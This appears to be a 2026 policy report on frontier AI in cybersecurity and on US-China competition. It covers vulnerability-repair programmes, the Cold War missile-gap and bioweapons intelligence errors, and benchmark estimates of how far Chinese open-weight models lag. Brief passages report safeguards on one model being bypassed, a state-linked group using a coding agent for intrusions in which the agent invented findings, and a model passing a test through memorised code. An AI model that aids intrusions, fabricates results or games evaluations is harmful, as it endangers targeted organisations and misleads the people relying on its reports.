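Trump also ordered a clearinghouse to stop government and industry from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute the patches. A separate provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

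The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, twelve days after its deadline. The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

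The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury leads the vulnerability clearinghouse but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. It also warns that a central store of threat data and model details would attract attackers. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be worth more to a hostile intelligence service than most of the networks it describes. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

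### Project Glasswing: flaws found and flaws repaired

The largest public attempt to use a lead in this way is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could search their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity.

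In the best-known success, Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The figure of 10,000 counts only discoveries, and Anthropic published no total for how many of those its partners had repaired.

It did publish one for open-source software, where it ran the search itself on more than 1,000 projects.

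| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by human reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking because maintainers had asked for direct reports. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out those that are taking longer. Even after a project patches its code, users aren't protected until they install the patch.

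Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low repair count strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic had reasons for both the low count and the missing details. Publishing an unrepaired flaw tells attackers where to look, and most maintainers were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows before disclosure. Anthropic also admitted that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

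By early September the 90 days had passed for the first reports, and the situation had improved only a little. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which roughly 2,500 had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421, so about 8% or 17% of the reported flaws had been fixed, depending on which count is right. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his counts come from Anthropic's records.

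Not all 26,153 findings are weaknesses that an adversary could use. Some are false alarms, some are harmless, and other researchers had already reported a few. But the slow repairs are a serious problem for the hardening view. Finding flaws is now the quick part of the work, so a better model adds little to the defences of a maintainer who is still working through last month's reports.

Organisations have patched more flaws in code they control, even with a weaker model than Mythos. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. As of 22 May, the Cloud Security Alliance had counted only 97 confirmed patches, across all severities, from the open-source search with Mythos. Anthropic explains that the customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

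### Who should get the model first

Defenders disagree about how widely developers should release models with strong cyber skills. Wide release would let every hospital's software supplier use them to search for flaws, but would also give them to attackers. In May Anthropic argued for restricting release because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, after someone had reportedly bypassed its safeguards, suggests the worry was reasonable.

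Restricting access leaves out most defenders. After the expansion described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 200 organisations had access, a tiny fraction of those that run critical systems. Rosen and Covino think limited access helps defenders only if someone shares the findings fast enough for others to patch. They want the director of national intelligence to run a central hub for sharing them, with channels to industry and other agencies.

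The exposure sum can show when restricting a model hurts a defender who has no access to it. Suppose a software maker needs six months to make a repair, and the adversary lags by five months if the model stays restricted.

- If everyone gets the model on the first day and attackers get past its safeguards, the maker is exposed for the full six months.
- If the model stays restricted and the maker gets access after three months, it finishes the repair in month nine. The adversary has had the capability since month five, so the exposure is four months.
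- If the maker has to wait eight months, it finishes in month fourteen and is exposed for nine.

Restricting access to a capable AI system protects even the defenders who don't yet have it, as long as they get access before the adversary catches up. A restricted programme therefore needs to admit new defenders steadily and give early access to those who take longest to fix their systems. If safeguards could reliably stop attackers from misusing the system, wide release would be better for every defender, because they could all start at once while the adversary still had to wait.

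OpenAI also restricts access, but less narrowly. Its Daybreak programme lets vetted security companies build its most capable models into their products and services, so a small bank could benefit without obtaining the model. A companion programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, addresses the burden on volunteer maintainers. Security engineers check each finding before it reaches a maintainer, then help write and test the patch. The PHP audit was part of this programme. Ten weeks was a long time, but the maintainers received help with repairs as well as the findings, and many of the projects scanned for Glasswing did not get that help.

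### Turning a short lead into a lasting one

Jim Mitre's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, December 2026) extends the argument from software repair to national strategy. Mitre argues that private firms and universities will make most of the important discoveries using commercial models, and that the results will spread quickly to America's rivals. Leading at the frontier is therefore necessary but not enough. The government also needs what he calls a "conversion machine", an institutional ability to spot a breakthrough, judge what it means for security and put it to use before a rival does. Most of the relevant advances today are in cybersecurity, but he expects others in fields such as biology, codebreaking and electronic warfare.

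Repairs are a good example of conversion because they keep their value after the lead has gone. A flaw that Mozilla closed in April stays closed when an adversary gets an equally good model in October, whereas a new method of attack works only until the target repairs the weakness. But repairs to shared software make a country safer without putting it ahead of others, since China can install the PHP patch as easily as the United States can. A government that wanted dominance might therefore be tempted to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. The NSA has a practical reason to do so because it breaks into foreign networks, although it also helped to set up the clearinghouse.

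Others doubt that a lead in AI turns so readily into a strategic advantage. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute questions whether breakthroughs in American laboratories give the armed forces a durable and exclusive edge. Matan Chorev of RAND, interviewed in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, expects major powers to find dominance harder to achieve than they hope because they still depend on others for resources and markets. These doubts weaken the case for Mitre's wider ambitions more than the case for hardening, because a pumping station that nobody can reach from the internet is safer whichever country leads in AI.

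Repair is also never finished. Mozilla's tenfold increase came from switching to a newer model, and the next one may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Two days after the PHP patch, the project disclosed a related flaw that affected fully updated versions. Jake Williams, a security consultant, told *WIRED* that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", and he is probably right about any one program. But companies keep writing new code, so a government has to budget for repairs every year.

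### Where hardening fails

Some systems will never get a patch. The official PHP fixes covered version 8.2 and later, while 27% of PHP sites still ran PHP 7 and 7.7% ran PHP 5, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026). Others began adapting the fix for some older versions the same day, but by one estimate more than 800,000 internet hosts ran versions too old for any fix. Such systems stay exposed until someone replaces or disconnects them.

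Blocking attacks on a vulnerable system, or disconnecting it, can be quick. Cloudflare's filters against the PHP attack went live about nine hours before the announcement and protected customers who had not yet updated. The FBI advised organisations that could not patch to take their sites offline, and Britain took down 32 government services, largely as a precaution. A utility can likewise disconnect an old controller long before replacing it, and so avoid most of the 11 to 14 months in the table, but staff then have to go to the pumping station to do work they used to do remotely.

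Those staff are scarce, as are the people who write and test patches. The PHP Foundation called its two-year delay "a structural failure" and blamed its security team's decision process and lack of resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). Executive Order 14409 expands a hiring scheme for federal cybersecurity specialists, but that does little for an unpaid maintainer or a rural water board. Most critical infrastructure is also privately owned. The owner pays for repairs, but the public suffers much of the harm from an outage, so an owner left alone will tend to repair too little. Grants or legal duties would address that directly, whereas Gold Eagle can only tell the owner which repairs are urgent.

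Biological threats are the hardest case. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to generate new viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Those viruses do not attack people, but OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April over biosecurity concerns. A defender cannot find and fix weaknesses in the human body in advance, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Scientists have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a specific vaccine, which then has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people.

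Rosen and Covino want AI companies to reserve some computing power for defensive research, including on biosecurity. A government could use its lead to prepare faster detection and vaccine production, but it could not eliminate the exposure window the way it can for a browser. Keeping the most dangerous capabilities and materials away from attackers is therefore more valuable in biology than in software, even if it delays them by only months.

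## The case that the threat is overstated

Faster procurement, chip controls and repairs to old equipment all cost money, and sceptics doubt that the threat justifies the expense. They accept that attackers use AI, but they object to planning around an adversary that nobody has observed, one with the best models and no constraints. They argue that a government that plans this way will never have done enough, gets much of its evidence from people who benefit from alarm, and may provoke the race it fears.

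### How large a lead is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he argued that any slowdown should be no greater than America's lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake those in democracies. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible".

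Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that several people in Washington had told her tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Any lead could be larger, so a government that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to wait. To know when it can slow down without falling behind, it needs to know how long it would need to slow down for safety and how much each month of slowing would shorten its lead. Amodei's one or two years is a rough answer to the first question. On the second, he assumes that China would continue at full speed, so each month of slowing would shorten the lead by a month. With a lead of six or seven months, the United States would have to roughly double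 it to slow down for even one year without falling behind.

The United States may be able to slow its AI development without losing its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they learn from American models and copy methods that American laboratories have already proved. If each month of American delay held China back by half a month, a six-month lead would last through a twelve-month slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because he estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Neither essay proves that the lead is safe, but both suggest that evidence could settle how much speed the United States needs to keep it.

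Tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, so Qian asks why so many people still believe that China is catching up or winning. She argues that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, generalise from individual examples, and count its advantages in other areas without checking whether those advantages produce better models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

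Qian's argument works well against the fear that China will suddenly take the lead. It is less relevant to a water utility, which may be vulnerable to a model well behind the frontier.

### Who benefits from alarm

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2017 and describes how companies have used it to seek military contracts and looser regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though a real threat could also explain the increase.

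AI laboratories also have a financial reason to advertise danger, because they carry heavy debts and need investors to believe that their models are powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the laboratories' announcements about dangerous models could be classed as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a term for marketing that works by frightening customers. But Woodward and Rogoyski also think that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so one can distrust the publicity without dismissing the threat. Amodei's call to slow down is harder to explain as salesmanship, although he also wants tighter controls on his Chinese competitors.

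Intelligence agencies ask to be trusted because they can see secret evidence. But the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 did not specifically cite any, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, and much of its reasoning matched what experts had been saying publicly for months. The unnamed outside experts in The Cipher Brief who saw no wholly novel threat had examined the models themselves.

An earlier espionage campaign supports those experts. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded. The tools were mostly open source, and the agent invented some of its findings, so the operators had to check them. The campaign was new in that one group could attack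 so many targets with so little labour. Attacks on that scale could still do a great deal of harm, so "no wholly novel threat" supports keeping familiar defences but hardly justifies spending less on them.

### Whether alarm provokes a race

If Washington assumes that Beijing will accept no limits and seeks an overwhelming lead in response, Beijing has reason to do the same. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (reported in *AI slow down*, Kumari, 2026), and a Chinese planner who took that literally would find it hard to recommend restraint.

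Even an American proposal to slow down can look hostile from China. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese commentators described both Amodei's proposal and the opposition to it as attempts to contain China. One predicted that no American company would slow down. Global Times is a state newspaper, and its articles cannot show what Chinese leaders would have done if Washington had behaved differently. Provocation is therefore the least well documented of the sceptics' three claims in the case of AI. The Cold War offers better evidence on all three, because historians can compare what each side believed with what the other side had.

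### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast up to ten operational missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. The table in *Closing the Missile Gap*, based on Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares the next major forecast, from late 1959, with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviet Union had.

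| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. They had mistakenly treated what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. The figure of 500 missiles began as a number the analysts "selected arbitrarily" in 1957 to see whether the Soviet economy could afford such a force. They calculated that it could, for $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, but admitted they had no direct evidence of launch sites or preparations for mass production.

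By August 1959 the Soviet Union had made only 15 further test flights since the previous November, when a panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 in that period. The panel stopped describing the programme as a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. The next forecast based its low figures on the output of one factory and its high figures on the output of two.

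Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of these SS-6 missiles. The SS-6 was huge and hard to handle, and its fuel was too cold to keep in the missile for long. The Soviet Union was already developing a smaller missile with storable fuel. The agencies' best evidence for mass deployment was that the Soviet Union was still testing the SS-6, but testing was just as consistent with a plan to replace it.

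The forecasters also had interests. In 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the director of central intelligence 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. But even the Army and Navy's forecast was more than double the actual number. Interests can explain why the services disagreed, but not why every forecast was too high. That error came from a shared assumption about deployment.

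Lowering the estimate was politically difficult. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts now asked what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, insisted that the change also reflected better evidence.

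By April a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. The Air Force argued that the missiles must be somewhere the agencies had not looked. This was possible, since American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. But CIA analysts calculated that a 500-missile programme would need up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

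Satellite photographs settled the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and in spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that summer, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force still thought about 50 launchers likely. One of its reasons, recorded in the same estimate, was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which is weak evidence of how many launchers existed.

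### Team B

The agencies then made the opposite mistake, underestimating how fast the Soviet Union would build ICBMs during the 1960s. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of chronic underestimation. In 1976 President Ford's administration invited outside experts, who became known as Team B, to examine the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write a competing assessment. The organisers chose people known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions, and did not set up a third team to argue that the CIA was too alarmed.

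Team B complained that the CIA counted weapons and paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders wanted. It concluded that they were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. One of its forecasts was that the Soviet Union would have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.

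Team B's worst reasoning was about submarines. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect American submarines without listening for them. But because Team B was sure that Soviet leaders wanted such a system, it suggested that they might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed.

This reverses the effect the evidence should have had. If finding signs of a weapon would make its existence more likely, then searching and finding none must make it less likely, if only slightly. Team B filled the gap in the evidence with its belief about Soviet intentions, so no search could have proved it wrong. The Los Alamos paper's argument that a rival would hide any AI breakthrough has the same weakness unless someone specifies what signs such a breakthrough would leave.

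### The programme that Western governments missed

People who favour worst-case planning can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme in reply. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that also did real work on vaccines and medicines. At its height the whole Soviet programme may have employed about 60,000 people, and one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced roughly 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year of wartime mobilisation.

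Western governments had some evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible, but his team later showed that the victims had breathed in spores carried by the wind from the laboratory. By 1984 the United States was formally accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Its intelligence agencies had recognised that a programme existed but not how large it was.

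Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American inspectors visited several sites in 1991, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the following year. If Pasechnik had not defected, Western governments might have gone on underestimating the programme for years.

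The Soviet biological weapons programme also counts partly against worst-case planning. Alibek later recalled that Soviet weapons scientists did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. Planning against an unconstrained adversary that did not exist helped Soviet officials justify a real programme of their own. This is a clearer example of provocation than anything yet documented in AI.

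False alarms may also have given sceptics a reason to doubt the better-founded suspicions about Sverdlovsk. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins in South-East Asia as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the samples they examined were mostly bee droppings, though some former officials still defend the accusation.

### When finding nothing is informative

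The cases differ mainly in how easy the weapons were to see.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Faulty step | What corrected it, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Test flights, Soviet boasts, no confirmed bases | Assuming that a missile still in testing would be widely deployed | Satellite photographs and a well-placed spy |
| Team B | Weapon counts, writings on strategy | Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment | Stating in advance what a real system would reveal |
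| Biological weapons | An outbreak, unusual buildings, scattered reports | Judging the programme's size from what was visible | Defectors and inspections |

Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a rival has ten missile bases, scattered at random, and that photographs cover half of the country. If the bases exist, the chance that the photographs miss all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so finding none should convince the analysts that there are no such bases. But if a search has only a 10% chance of recognising a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory, finding nothing should lower a 50% estimate only to about 47%. The failure to find more germ factories was therefore very weak evidence that no others existed, unlike the failure to find ICBMs once satellite coverage was adequate.

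Sceptics have better grounds for doubting that a rival is secretly training a frontier model than for doubting that it has stolen one. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large building and as much power as a small city, so a government that looks carefully and finds no such cluster has good reason to doubt that a model is being trained where it looked. A stolen model might run on 64 accelerators in an ordinary data centre, where nobody outside would notice. Renting chips or spreading training over several sites makes secret training harder to detect too, so a planner has to ask how likely the searchers were to find a programme or a stolen model if it existed.

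Analysts can guard against the errors of 1957 and 1976 by writing down each step between the evidence and the forecast. A claim that a rival has enough electricity to train a frontier model should be followed by evidence that it has the chips, and then by evidence that it is using them. Without that evidence, the forecast describes only what the rival could do, and the people who fund defences should know that. Competing teams can also help, provided someone is assigned to argue for a lower estimate.

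None of this shows whether governments overestimate threats more often than they underestimate them. Three cases are far too few, and writers choose famous ones because they make a point. An overestimate with a date attached is also easier to detect, because the missiles do not appear on time, while an underestimate can go unnoticed for as long as the other side keeps its secret. Even for Iraq alone, the answer depends on the year one starts from. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than Western agencies had believed. In 2002 the American and British governments, determined not to be fooled again, told the public that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and after the invasion they found none.

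## How far behind adversaries are

Anyone can download and test most of the best Chinese AI models, so planners can measure how far those models trail American ones. The *capability lag* is the number of months between one party's first use of a capability and another's. Most published estimates approximate it by comparing the release dates of open-weight and closed models. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, the results also serve as estimates of China's lag. These estimates do not cover models built in Russia, Iran or North Korea.

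### How to measure a lag

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run a test on the follower's best model and note the score.
2. Find the date when the leader first released a model that scored about as well.
3. Subtract that date from the release date of the follower's model.

The measured gap between adversaries' models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test that summer, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The other used simulated networks, in which a model has to carry an attack through many steps. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation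 (CAISI) at NIST, reports general and cyber ability separately. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used published scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Release of that model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | Better than Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Under 2 |
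| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Combined general score (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

The model's developer reported the shortest lag, and the longest came from the test most like a real intrusion. But AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

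These figures apply to the day of release, and the lag then grows until the follower releases something better. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched on the narrow tasks was more than five months old.

### What the main evaluators found

Epoch AI allows for this growth by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaging the results, which gives its figure of four months. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the older closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. This rule is generous because a model that is probably slightly worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

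CAISI has published longer lags. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students taking an exam. It gave each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

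A single estimate of how far a model lags hides differences between fields. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general but only four on cyber tasks. AISI put DeepSeek V4 about five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. The cyber figures are more useful to planners concerned about hacking.

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4 lagged by more than seven months on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. It performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier.

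AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also doubts that they predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) provides early evidence from July tests of Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but well short of the leading American models' 28.5. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months.

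Another method compares models by their time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks would take a person. A study of offensive cyber tasks, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, found that the older GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months. Ten security professionals helped estimate the task times. The best models completed half of the tasks that took an expert 3.2 hours.

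### Results since October 2026

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October.

Z.ai itself had reported much better results. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged by that test alone, China would have had no lag. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) took a middle position in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. But the two models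 may not be equally good at this, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

Other reports compare scores, which cannot be converted into months of lag. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), said in October that the best Chinese models trailed by a record low of 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap looks much larger in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which in late November gave Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model.

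Easy tests understate the gap in ability between models. In CAISI's spring evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it shrank on cyber tasks between 2025 and July 2026, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of the average general lag rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's October estimate is longer than AISI's July estimate for narrow tasks, but the two organisations used different tests.

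### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. V4 was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used private questions. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's four-month estimate relies on public benchmarks, so that correction would bring it close to CAISI's eight.

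Memory causes a similar problem. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted changes, but that doesn't help it with a program it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memory makes the true lag longer than the measured one only if Chinese models depend on it more.

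American developers also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so an unreleased American model may be further ahead than the index shows.

### Why it may be shorter

China may have unreleased models too. In August Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and by the end of September the weights were public. A Chinese intelligence service could get the same early access, and a lag based on public release dates would then overstate how far behind it is by the number of weeks it had the model before release.

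A secret model far better than the public ones is less likely. Chinese companies keep some models closed, but the ones that outsiders can test are not obviously better than the open ones. Alibaba's hosted Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in the spring, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. A state model trained in secret would not appear in that index, but training it would take a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide.

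The tests may also underestimate what a determined attacker can get out of an open-weight model. AISI did not tune the Chinese models for its tasks and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. An attacker can train a model specifically for intrusion. Some private testers also run models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's scores.

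Adversaries can remove the lag through theft or false accounts. Attackers have already used hosted Claude and GPT models, so such access is better documented than secret state models as a reason for a short lag.

### The best model and the model a service can run

A country's best model may not be the one its spies and soldiers use. Even in the United States, GPT-4 took almost 14 months to reach a top-secret network. There is no comparable public figure for China. An intelligence service that takes three months to install and approve a model six months behind the frontier will be nine months behind. If its American counterpart needs four months to do the same with a frontier model, the gap between the two services is only five months.

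Open weights make part of this easier, because an intelligence service can copy the files without negotiating with a foreign supplier, but it still needs enough chips. How much that matters depends on the operation. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. If attempts are independent, an attacker whose model succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while an attacker whose model succeeds 70% of the time needs only two.

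Those extra runs are cheap. AISI estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 on that network cost about $46. Even if Kimi K3 cost twice as much, 22 attempts would cost about $2,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, the first few failures might alert staff and end the operation.

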